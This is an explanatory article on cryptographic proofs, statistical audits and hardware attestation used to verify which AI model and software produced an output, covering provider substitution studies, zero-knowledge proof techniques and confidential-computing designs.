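# Cryptographic proof and hardware attestation of how an AI output was produced

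## Claims about how an AI output was produced

A process claim is a provider's account of the computation behind an AI output: which model ran, on what input, inside what software and after what training. It is distinct from a claim that the output is good. The prover makes the claim and supplies evidence for it, and the verifier checks that evidence. Verification methods draw on cryptography, security features of processors and statistics. Verification matters because most people use large AI models as a remote service, sending text to a provider that runs the model on its own machines and sends text back.

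Suppose a company pays for answers from Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model with 405 billion parameters. The provider could secretly run the 70-billion-parameter version, or a compressed copy of the large one, and keep the savings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and describes the problem as information asymmetry. The provider knows which model ran, but the customer gets a fluent answer under the expected model name either way.

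### What the provider computes

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that training sets, and a procedure for combining them with a text. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, it runs the tokens through the model's layers and computes a score for every token that could come next. A sampling step then picks one, using a random seed and a "temperature" that controls how likely it is to pick a lower-scoring token. The next pass starts with that token added to the text. Most of the arithmetic in a pass is matrix multiplication, which multiplies tables of weights by tables of intermediate values called activations. Each entry of the result is a sum of many products.

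Computers usually hold these values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. A machine that keeps three digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds away each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that on a working server the order depends partly on how many other requests share the chip at that moment. An honest provider therefore often cannot reproduce its own answer word for word. The paper cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which sent one prompt 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, always taking the top-scoring token, and got 80 different outputs.

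Quantization replaces a model's floating-point numbers with integers or lower-precision numbers. For example, 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels. Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 200 at 4 bits, while the 70-billion-parameter version takes 140 at 16 bits. Using less memory lets a provider run the model on fewer chips. This isn't improper in itself, and many providers declare the precision they serve, but it becomes a problem when they don't.

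### How often the wrong model answers

Auditors have measured substitution from the outside, by comparing a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, formulated this comparison as a statistical test and found that 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints (each one provider's address for one model) differed from Meta's released weights in the summer of 2024. The test is sensitive to any change in the distribution of answers, so the 11 include endpoints serving quantized or otherwise adjusted versions of the right model.

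A more recent audit of a documented marketplace found little outright model substitution. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies. The endpoints offered 13 open models between them. For a total cost of $7.20, Parikh sent each endpoint 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a poet", four times each, and compared the answers with stored profiles of 94 models. Of the 96 endpoints, 92 were identified as the model they claimed to serve. Another was consistent with the right model running with its reasoning mode off, and two stayed unresolved. The last was sold as Llama 4 Maverick but appeared to be a different model, Google's Gemma 4. Maverick ranked 91st of 94 candidates as a match for its answers, its responses identified the model as Gemma 4, and its billed token counts on three test messages were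 exactly Gemma 4's.

Results for unofficial resellers are much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services used across 187 academic papers and tested three of them on eight models each. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed an identity test, and at two resellers the model sold as GPT-5 answered most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested 20 relays (intermediaries that forward requests to model companies) that sold OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. It used knowledge questions that the official models answer correctly and cheaper possible substitutes get wrong. Nine relays behaved unlike the official service on at least one model. These were seven of the ten that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that did not. With samples this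 small, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Neither team chose its services at random, so these counts do not give a failure rate for the whole market.

These tests also cannot prove which model ran. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as evidence of a model's identity, not as proof. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a relay can recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Quantized copies also often pass. The tests in *KBF* (2026) flagged none of nine provider backends, though some served 8-bit or 4-bit versions. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), none of three methods could reliably detect 8-bit copies of two models.

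A provider can also cheat on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) presents a test for this. When a provider swapped one answer in ten, the test detected it with 200 requests between 33% and 100% of the time across four main settings. Even a perfect detection rate would only describe the service over those 200 requests, and would give a customer no evidence about a particular answer. Cryptographic proof and hardware attestation aim to provide that evidence.

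### Four process claims

"It was Llama" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The claim that *this model* produced an output concerns the model's weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) distinguishes three levels at which people make this claim: the exact released weights, a named variant such as a dated release, and a family of related models. A provider that quantizes Llama 3.1 405B can truthfully name the family even though it no longer runs the exact weights, so a claim has to state its level to be checkable.

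*This input* means that the model worked on the prompt the customer sent and on the documents or data the provider says it used. Relays can read and rewrite whatever passes through them. Wu and colleagues found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The input may have contained extra text, or the relay may have inflated the count; the customer cannot tell which. When a program fetches data from the web, evidence can tie the data to a particular site, but the site may be wrong, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

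A third claim, *this surrounding software*, covers everything around the weights: hidden instructions (the system prompt), the template that formats a conversation, filters, tools and sampling settings. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, scanned 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% departed from the model's official template, some of them by adding hidden instructions. When the same team left the weights unchanged but added a system prompt consisting of one blank space, the audit test of Gao and colleagues wrongly rejected three of five models. Surrounding software may also explain a result in the reseller audit. All three resellers passed the identity test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model's accuracy on a medical exam was about 37% through them and 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

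*This training* is the claim that the weights came from the declared data by the declared procedure. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists ways this claim can fail. A company that sells fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data, may skip part of the data, and a training pipeline may leave out privacy steps that its owner promised. Proof that certain weights produced an answer does not show how those weights were trained.

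### A quality the buyer cannot see

Economists sort the properties of a good by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can see the colour of a shirt before buying it and can judge the taste of a meal by eating it, but someone who has eaten an egg still cannot tell whether the hen laid it in a barn or a cage. Economists call a property that the buyer cannot judge even after using the good a credence attribute, and have studied how sellers of such goods behave, both in theory and in experiments.

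Many customers cannot tell which model they are paying for, even after using it. Zhang and colleagues suspected that one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, so they ran Qwen and the real GPT-4o-mini on standard tests. Qwen scored 42.9% and GPT-4o-mini 44.6% on graduate-level science questions, but on competition mathematics they scored 3.3% and 14.4%. A customer who never asks hard mathematical questions could use the substitute for months without noticing.

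A customer can check which model a provider is running before buying its output. The provider publishes a short fingerprint of the model it sells, and the customer's software sends a prompt only after receiving evidence that a model with this fingerprint is running. This works most directly with secure hardware, which can supply the evidence before the first prompt. A mathematical proof about a particular answer cannot exist before the answer does, so the customer would withhold payment until the proof arrives.

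### The basic tools

A hash function turns data of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same data always gives the same string, changing one bit gives an unrelated string, and for a good hash function nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same result. A provider can therefore publish the hash of its weights as a commitment, which doesn't reveal the weights but prevents the provider from later passing off other weights as the committed ones. If someone could guess the data and check the guess by hashing it, the provider mixes in a secret random number before hashing.

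Checking a plain hash requires all the data. A Merkle tree allows a check of one piece. Take four blocks of weights, A, B, C and D, and a hash function H:

- left = H(H(A), H(B))
- right = H(H(C), H(D))
- root = H(left, right)

The provider publishes only the root. To show that C belongs to the committed data, the provider sends C, H(D) and `left`. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get `right`, combines `left` with `right`, and checks the result against the root. Blocks A, B and D stay private. With about a million blocks, the proof needs only 20 hashes besides the block itself.

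A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a stated computation was satisfied and reveals nothing else about the private data in it. Commitments and signatures fix data and statements, but they do not show that a computation took place. A provider might use a zero-knowledge proof to prove the statement "I know weights that match this commitment, and a forward pass with them on this prompt gives these scores." To do so, the provider rewrites the forward pass as a large set of equations over whole numbers, which is one reason quantization comes up so often in this subject. Allen and colleagues note that engineers often use the term "zero-knowledge proof" loosely for proofs that are short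 and quick to check but hide nothing.

Such a proof is useful because it is sound, meaning that a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability. Soundness usually comes from random checks. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a verifier who compares them at one point, chosen at random from a billion, has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of mistaking one for the other. Real proof systems do this with more complicated curves. Soundness applies only to the statement as written, so if the statement leaves out the commitment to the weights, the proof doesn't show whose weights were used.

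Another approach uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area in which code runs protected from the machine's owner and operating system. Normally, an operating system can read and change the memory of every program it runs. The processor hashes the TEE's code when loading it and signs the hash with a key held in the hardware. This signed statement of which code is on which device is called an attestation, and a customer can check it remotely.

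The remaining method is re-execution, which means running all or a sample of the same computation again. The verifier needs the computation's full specification, which for Karvonen and colleagues includes the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed. The verifier must also allow for rounding differences. In some schemes, such as the one Ong and colleagues (2025) propose in *TOPLOC*, the provider saves activation fingerprints, which are compact records of intermediate values that the verifier can compare with those from a later re-run.

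### What a signature establishes alone

The easiest evidence for a provider to offer is a signed statement, such as a signed log of requests or a signed label on an image or text that names the tool that produced it. A valid signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but readers must trust the signer that the statement is true. When Parikh reported the Maverick finding, the provider replied that the endpoint served Meta's official 8-bit release, and did not address the token counts. A signature on that reply would have proved that the provider wrote it, but not that the endpoint served that release.

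A signature still has uses. A provider that signs a false statement will have difficulty disowning it in a contract dispute. And if a customer trusts the model company but not the reseller in between, the company's signature over the prompt, the model name and the answer would expose tampering along the way. Wu and colleagues say the protection from such schemes depends on which items are signed and which signers the client trusts. In an ordinary relay, the operator controls both the model name in the response and the invoice, so neither is evidence beyond the operator's own claim. An attestation is also a signature, but it is more credible because the key is held in a chip that is supposed to prevent the provider from using it at will.

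People disagree about what evidence is needed beyond a provider's signed statement. Supporters of mathematical proof want evidence that anyone can check without trusting the provider or a chip maker. Those who prefer attested hardware are willing to trust the manufacturer so that large models can run at close to normal speed. Supporters of re-running argue that repeating a random sample of the work will expose systematic cheating with a small fraction of the computation needed to prove everything. Sceptics say that a well-documented process can still produce a bad answer, and that buyers would do better to test the answer itself.

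## The case for mathematical proof of the computation

Xia and colleagues note that the guarantee from a mathematical proof depends on cryptographic assumptions rather than trust in a chip maker. The usual assumption is that nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, a puzzle about very large numbers, in a reasonable time. Much of the encryption on the internet already relies on this assumption. Anyone who receives the proof can check it on an ordinary computer without a copy of the model, so the provider can keep the weights secret.

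Much of the work on these proofs comes from universities. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) starts from a legal case in which investigators send test prompts to a hosted model to see whether it produces illegal output. The company will not hand over the weights, and it could doctor the answers. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical in which regulators query a service anonymously, then demand a proof of the answer and penalize a provider that cannot supply one. The provider would then have to prove only a small share of its answers.

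Companies have taken up the idea too. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by staff of Lagrange Labs and researchers at several universities. Attestable, a start-up founded in 2025, has raised $20 million to develop proofs that AI companies and governments could show one another. "We mathematically prove what everyone does," its chief executive, Yogev Bar-On, said in CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*.

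The provider wants to prove that y = f(x, w), where x is the prompt, w the secret weights, f the model's published structure and y the output. Most open-source systems that can prove this for large language models use the same few techniques.

### Committing to the weights

The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. A plain hash would fix them, but the verifier will later need something a hash cannot supply, which is the value of a particular weighted sum of the weights. Sun and colleagues' system, zkLLM, therefore uses a scheme called Hyrax. It works with points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together much as numbers can. Everyone agrees on a list of points G₁, G₂ and so on, and one more point H. For weights w₁, w₂, … and a secret random number r, the commitment is

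w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + rH

The term rH hides the weights. To find other weights with the same commitment, a cheating provider would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the data, so the provider can prove the value of a weighted sum without revealing any single weight. Hyrax arranges the weights in a square and commits to each row, so a million weights need about a thousand points. The provider does this work once and reuses the commitment for every customer, as Qu and colleagues point out.

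Some proof schemes, including the one in DeepProve, begin with a "trusted setup", in which someone generates secret numbers and must then destroy them, because anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. Hyrax does not need this step.

### Turning the model into integers

The proof works in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a large prime p. Results that pass p − 1 wrap round to 0, like hours on a clock. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) are exact, so there are no rounding errors. But the field has no fractions in the ordinary sense, so the provider has to quantize the model first.

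Qu and colleagues represent a real number x as an integer q, using the formula x = S(q − z), where S is the size of one step and z is the integer that stands for zero. With S = 0.01 and z = 100, the number −0.37 becomes 63. Their system uses 16 bits for each number, which allows about 65,000 values.

Multiplication makes the integers grow. Ignoring z for simplicity, 1.51 × 2.53 becomes 151 × 253 = 38,203. This is in steps of 0.0001, so the model divides by 100 and rounds to 382 to return to steps of 0.01. The provider must prove that it rounded correctly, but it doesn't have to prove a division. It can supply 382 and show that the remainder, 38,203 − 382 × 100 = 3, lies between −50 and 49.

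Square roots are proved the same way. To prove that the square root of 27 rounds to 5, the provider shows that 4 × 27 = 108 is at least 9² = 81 and less than 11² = 121. Some earlier systems simulated each operation step by step and, according to Qu and colleagues, needed thousands of separate relations to prove one division. Qu and colleagues also combine consecutive roundings. Normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, needs a mean, a variance and a square root. Rounding only the final result replaces three checks with one and never makes the result less accurate.

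### Proving a matrix product with sumcheck

A verifier could check a matrix product by computing it again, but would need the weights and as much time as the provider. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in the early 1990s, replaces that work with a check at a random point. Take two small matrices:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

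The top-left entry of AB is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. To prove this, the prover draws a line through the two numbers in A's first row. The line 1 + X equals 1 at X = 0 and 2 at X = 1. For B's first column, the line 5 + 2X equals 5 at X = 0 and 7 at X = 1. Multiplying the lines gives

g(X) = (1 + X)(5 + 2X) = 5 + 7X + 2X²

At X = 0 this is 5 and at X = 1 it is 14, so the entry is g(0) + g(1) = 19. The protocol then runs as follows:

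1. The prover claims that the sum is 19 and sends the coefficients 5, 7 and 2.
2. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 19.
3. The verifier picks a random element of the field, say 3, and computes the polynomial there: 5 + 21 + 18 = 44.
4. The verifier obtains the values of the two original lines at X = 3, which are 4 and 11, and checks that 4 × 11 = 44.

The values in the last step come from the commitments. The first line's value at 3 is (−2 × 1) + (3 × 2) = 4, a weighted sum of the committed numbers 1 and 2. The prover can prove such a sum without revealing the numbers, and the verifier can be sure the prover did not choose the value to suit the challenge.

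Now suppose the prover claims 20. The true polynomial would fail the second step, so the prover has to send a false one whose values at 0 and 1 add to 20. One candidate is 5 + 9X + X², which gives 5 and 15. At X = 3 it gives 5 + 27 + 9 = 41, but the committed lines still give 44, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The difference between this false polynomial and the true one is 2X − X², which is zero only at X = 0 and X = 2. The prover would have escaped detection if the verifier had picked either value. No false polynomial can give the prover more than two such values, because the verifier accepts only polynomials of degree 2 or less, and two distinct polynomials of that kind agree at no more than two points. If the field has |F| elements, a cheating prover therefore escapes with probability at most 2/|F|. Fields used with elliptic curves have about 2²⁵⁴ elements, so this probability is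 less than one in 10⁷⁶. An attacker would have a better chance attacking the commitment. Qu and colleagues estimate the security of their curve at around 100 bits, which means breaking it would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Longer sums take more rounds. A sum of four products needs two variables, because two binary digits can label four terms. In the first round, the prover adds up the terms over the second variable and sends the resulting polynomial in the first. The verifier then picks a random value for the first variable, which leaves a sum half as long to check in the second round. A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds, and the chance that a false sum escapes detection rises to at most 24/|F|.

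The verifier does not have to check each entry of AB separately either. It picks random numbers for the rows and columns, say 2 and 3, and uses them to blend each matrix:

- Rows of A: −1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (5, 6)
- Columns of B: −2 × (5, 7) + 3 × (6, 8) = (8, 10)

Blending the four entries of AB (19, 22, 43 and 50) with the same weights gives 100, which equals the sum 5 × 8 + 6 × 10. If the prover had changed the 19 to 20, the blend would be 102 and would no longer match that sum. One sumcheck on the sum therefore tests the whole product.

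Supporters emphasize how slowly the prover's extra work grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying an m × n matrix by an n × p matrix takes m × n × p multiplications. Sun and colleagues report that the extra work for the sumcheck is proportional to only mn + np. For two square matrices with 4,096 rows each, mn + np is about 34 million, while the matrix product takes about 69 billion multiplications. However, operations in a large field are much slower than a chip's ordinary arithmetic, and matrix products are only part of the proof.

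### Proving the other functions by table lookup

Between matrix products, a language model applies functions that are hard to express in finite-field arithmetic. ReLU, one of the simplest, replaces negative numbers with zero, but a finite field has no built-in distinction between positive and negative numbers. Softmax takes a list of scores, raises the constant e to the power of each one, and divides each result by their total so that they add up to 1.

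The provider and the verifier agree on a table of correct input–output pairs. A tiny table for ReLU would hold (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and turns each pair (x, y) into the number x + 10y, so the table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. If the provider falsely claims that ReLU(−1) is 1, its pair becomes −1 + 10 = 9, which is not in the table.

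The provider must also show that all its secret values are in the table without revealing which entries it used. For this, zkLLM relies on an identity between two sums of fractions. If the secret values are s₁, s₂, … and the table entries are t₁, t₂, …, then every secret value is in the table exactly when there are numbers m₁, m₂, … such that

1/(X + s₁) + 1/(X + s₂) + … = m₁/(X + t₁) + m₂/(X + t₂) + …

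An honest provider sets each m to the number of times it looked up the corresponding table entry. For the secret values 11, 11 and −1, both sides equal 2/(X + 11) + 1/(X − 1). A forged 9 would add 1/(X + 9) to the left side, and no table entry could match it. The provider commits to its values and counts, the verifier picks a random X, and the provider uses sumcheck to prove that the two sums agree. Earlier lookup methods worked through the values in sequence, but the terms of these sums are independent, so a graphics processor can compute them at the same time.

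Table size limits this approach. A 16-bit input needs 65,536 entries, which is manageable, but softmax depends on a whole row of scores at once. Qu and colleagues calculate that a table for a row of 32 scores, at 16 bits each, would have to cover 2⁵¹² possible inputs.

Sun and colleagues avoid this problem in two steps. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the softmax result unchanged, so the provider first finds the number that makes the exponentials add up to 1 without division. That number is hard to verify directly, but the verifier can check that the results add up to 1, within a tolerance for rounding. This leaves one exponential for each score, and the second step shrinks its table by splitting the score into groups of digits. For example, e^(−4.257) is e^(−4.2) × e^(−0.057), so two tables of 100 entries each can replace one of 10,000.

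*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls zkLLM a milestone because it extended zero-knowledge proofs from image-recognition networks to language models of up to 13 billion parameters. It also describes another system that splits long inputs to ReLU, softmax and several other functions, using pieces of 5 to 12 bits.

### Linking the layers

Each sumcheck ends with a claim about a weighted sum of a layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs. zkLLM therefore works backwards from the final output, reducing the claim about each layer's output to a claim about its input. This leaves claims about the prompt, which the verifier can check directly, and claims about the weights, which the provider proves against the commitment.

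The provider's software also has to follow this order, which leaves processors idle when layers are small. Qu and colleagues avoid some of this waiting by having the provider commit to the rounded results inside the model beforehand, so the checks on different layers don't depend on one another and can run in parallel.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) goes further and gives every layer its own proof. The provider publishes a hash of the data at each boundary between layers, and the verifier checks that the hash at the end of one layer's proof matches the hash at the start of the next. Without this check, a provider could combine valid proofs about unrelated data. Wang calculates that a false result from a 32-layer model would pass with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

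Separate proofs also allow an auditor to check only some layers. Wang ranks layers by how strongly small disturbances in them affect the output. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, checking the top half by this ranking covers 64.7% of the total sensitivity, while checking a random half covers 54.3%. Wang presents this only as a way to save effort. A provider that knows which layers go unchecked can cheat in them, so full soundness requires checking every layer. NanoZK is also still far from handling large models. Its measurements of complete layers stop at a width of 128 numbers per token, while the smallest GPT-2 uses 768.

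*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the model by type of operation instead. It provides a proof method for each basic operation and combines these methods to fit the model, so a new model design does not need a new proof system.

### Replacing the verifier's challenges with hashes

In the protocol so far, the verifier picks each random number after the prover has sent its polynomial. A recording of the exchange would not convince anyone else, because the two could have agreed on the numbers in advance. A technique that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986 lets anyone check the proof. The prover computes each number itself by hashing everything it has sent up to that point.

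In the example with the false claim of 20, the prover needed the challenge to be 0 or 2. It cannot choose the challenge first, because the hash depends on the polynomial, and any change to the polynomial gives an unrelated challenge. But it can keep trying new polynomials in private until one works. This is infeasible in a field with 2²⁵⁴ elements. Some recent systems use 31-bit fields for speed, where a cheating prover would need only about a billion attempts, so they draw their challenges from a larger field.

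The resulting proof is a file that a regulator or a competitor can download and check years later. Not every zero-knowledge proof allows this. Qu and colleagues compare their system with protocols based on a technique called VOLE, which need a live exchange of gigabytes between provider and verifier and cannot use the Fiat–Shamir method. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies the method to a version of the DeepSeek model. It also nests proofs, so that one proof shows that others are valid, and the final proof stays the same size however large the model is.

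Sumcheck as described so far is not private. The coefficients 5, 7 and 2 reveal something about the matrices, and a verifier that collected enough of them could work out the weights. To prevent this, the prover adds a random polynomial, which it committed to beforehand, to each original polynomial, and the verifier runs the check on the combination. Sun and colleagues say this adds negligible work. The weights stay hidden from the verifier, but in zkLLM the model's structure, such as the number and sizes of its layers, remains public. The provider also still sees the prompt, because it needs it to run the model, as Wang says explicitly of NanoZK.

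### Proving a whole answer

Both zkLLM and zkGPT prove a single forward pass, which yields only one token. If a customer sends a 100-token prompt and gets a 500-token answer, the provider would have to prove 500 passes, over texts of 100 tokens, 101, and so on up to 599. Together these proofs would cover 174,750 tokens for a 600-token conversation.

An ordinary server stores intermediate values from earlier passes so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A proof that followed the server's steps would have to cover every read from and write to that memory, which also takes a lot of computation. Gailly and colleagues avoid both the recomputation and the memory checks by proving that the finished text is the model's correct output, without proving the steps the server took to generate it.

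A provider can prove how a model chose every token of an answer with a single pass over the finished text. In models with a causal mask, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the pass computes the same scores at each position that the model had when it chose the next token. Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and the answer "Paris", followed by a full stop. One pass gives the scores after "is" and after "Paris". The provider then proves that "Paris" had the top score in the first case and the full stop in the second. If the provider samples tokens at random, the statement being proved must also fix the random seed.

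*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses the causal mask in this way, but had to change the quantization for the method to be sound. Some quantization methods set the scale from the largest value in the text. With these methods, a large value at the 400th token would change the rounding at the 10th, so a single pass would no longer reproduce what the model computed when it had seen only ten tokens. zkAgent sets its scales from the weights alone, so they are the same for every text.

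zkAgent also proves more of the process around the model. zkGPT starts from a prompt that someone has already converted into numbers, but zkAgent includes that conversion and the choice of each output token. It is meant for AI agents, which alternate between writing text and using tools such as web searches. A dishonest provider could run the right model and feed it invented search results. To rule this out, zkAgent attaches further proofs that a tool's result came from an authenticated source or from running a given program.

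Other developers have also moved away from proving one token at a time. Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes batch proofs, each covering several tokens, for Google's Gemma 3. DeepProve also handles Gemma 3, in a 270-million-parameter version.

### The integer model and the floating-point model

The main technical objection is that the proof usually covers a different computation from the one that produced the answer. Providers serve models in floating-point arithmetic. To make a proof, the provider quantizes the model and runs it again in a finite field, and the proof covers this second run. Qu and colleagues call this the primary limitation of their system and say that most other systems share it.

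The two runs can produce different outputs. If the two best candidates for the next token score 7.412 and 7.409, rounding to the nearest hundredth makes them equal, and the integer model may pick the lower-scoring one. The rest of the answer can then differ too. A verifier that accepted small differences to allow for this would also let a dishonest provider make small changes undetected.

Supporters can reply that the provider should send the customer the integer model's answer, which is exactly what the proof covers. The objection then becomes a question about quality, and researchers have measured how much the integer versions lose. They mostly use perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to real text. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Qu and colleagues report these results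 for GPT-2:

| Test text | Floating point | 16-bit integers |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 29.3 | 29.5 |
| PTB | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| LAMBADA | 48.4 | 48.7 |

These are increases of between 0.6% and 1%. For NanoZK, Wang replaced the non-linear functions in three models with 16-bit tables and found that perplexity changed by less than 0.0001, the smallest difference the test could detect. The errors did not build up much from layer to layer. In a 12-layer model, using tables in every layer made the error about three times as large as using them in one. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy for DeepProve, which uses 12-bit integers.

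Wang's comparison with other systems lists a loss of less than 0.5% for zkLLM and 0.05% to 0.5% for zkGPT. The zkGPT figures are lower than those Qu and colleagues published, so it is better to rely on each team's own measurements.

These results suggest that quantization does little harm, but they come from small models. The largest in Wang's accuracy tests has 1.1 billion parameters. Perplexity is also an average over many tokens, so it would barely change with an occasional error in a long calculation, where one wrong digit can make the answer wrong.

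A more complete solution would be to serve customers with the integer model from the start, so that the provider proves the same run that answers them. Integers would also remove the rounding differences that stop a server from reproducing its own answers. Many AI chips already have fast circuits for 8-bit integers. Xia and colleagues list finding number formats that suit both the chip and the proof as an open problem. Researchers still have to show that such formats preserve accuracy in both training and use, and that different hardware produces identical results.

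Attestable's technical post, quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, describes proofs for Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest model that zkLLM handled. The company proves the non-linear functions in floating point and converts only the matrix products to 8-bit integers. However, it has not said which proof system it uses, and the post contains no analysis of soundness. As of August 2026, noze had also found no public software that outsiders could use to repeat the tests. Until Attestable publishes these details, its customers will have to trust that its proofs are sound.

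## The case for attested hardware

A provider that uses attestation can keep its model in floating-point arithmetic, without converting it into integers or equations. The model runs on an ordinary AI chip inside a trusted execution environment, and the hardware signs a record of the software it loaded. This avoids the main technical objection to mathematical proofs, because the evidence comes from the same run that produced the answer.

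Attestation also adds far less overhead than a proof. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports a throughput overhead of 35% to 63% for an 8-billion-parameter model running in the protected mode of an NVIDIA H200.

Supporters also value trusted execution environments for privacy, because they hide the prompt and the answer from the provider's staff and from the company that owns the servers. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider still reads the prompt. Privacy matters a great deal to some large customers. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in its data retention policy.

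### From start-up to answer

Kerner reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere launched an encrypted version of its hosting service, Model Vault, in September 2026. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how a customer's software checks the service. Suppose the customer wants an answer from Gemma, one of the open models it hosts.

The model runs in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and many can share one physical server. The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with keys that never leave the chip, so whoever controls the server cannot read the memory. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

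The evidence starts to build up when the machine boots. Each component hashes the next one before running it, and adds the hash to a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next component)

The final value depends on every component and on their order. A modified operating system cannot escape detection, because its hash is in the register before it starts to run. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists the measured components, which include the firmware, the core of the operating system, its start-up settings and a policy that limits which programs can run. The settings contain a root hash for the machine's read-only files. As with the root of a Merkle tree, changing any file would change this short value.

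The machine also generates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and puts the public key in the quote, which is the signed report of the measurements. Schambach and colleagues explain that Intel certifies a key for each of its processors, that key signs an attestation key, and the attestation key signs the quote. The verifier follows these signatures back to Intel. If they are valid, the quote came from a genuine Intel processor, not software imitating one.

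A genuine quote is useful only to someone who knows which measurements to expect. Cohere publishes the expected values in signed releases, which it records in a public log. It also says that the software is open source and that anyone who rebuilds it will get the same hashes. (At the launch, Kerner reported that Cohere planned to open the full serving software.) *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains why rebuilding matters. Whoever compiles a program can add a function that isn't in the published source, such as one that leaks prompts. If several parties compile the source and get identical files, they can rule this out.

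The customer's software can also carry the expected values. In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) describe a journal app that has the values compiled into its open-source code. The small company that sells the app's cloud processing, sol pbc, therefore cannot change what the app accepts without publishing a new release. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

Attestation can also protect a model's weights. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the weights are kept encrypted in ordinary storage, and a separate service holds the key. The protected program sends its quote to this service. If the measurements match the model owner's policy, the service encrypts the key with the public key in the quote and sends it back, so only that program can use it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a similar arrangement, in which the model owner defines the approved measurements.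 A developer can then run a model on someone else's servers without revealing the weights.

After these checks, the customer's software encrypts the prompt with the attested public key. Cohere's network equipment forwards the encrypted text but cannot read it. The protected machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it. According to Cohere, every response comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check.

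### Tying the evidence to one answer

These steps show that a machine with approved software holds a particular key. They do not necessarily show which model the machine ran.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the protected program be a generic loader that can run many models. Its hash is then the same whether it loads Gemma at full precision or a 4-bit copy. Cohere's list of measurements includes the firmware, the drivers, the operating system and the "inference workload", but does not mention the weights. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* allows a provider to put encrypted weights inside the software image or to load weights from separate storage. The image's hash covers the weights if they are inside it and the machine measures it. If they are in separate storage, an operator could swap them for a compressed copy and all the software checks would still pass. The claim about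 the model would then be false, although the customer's data would remain private.

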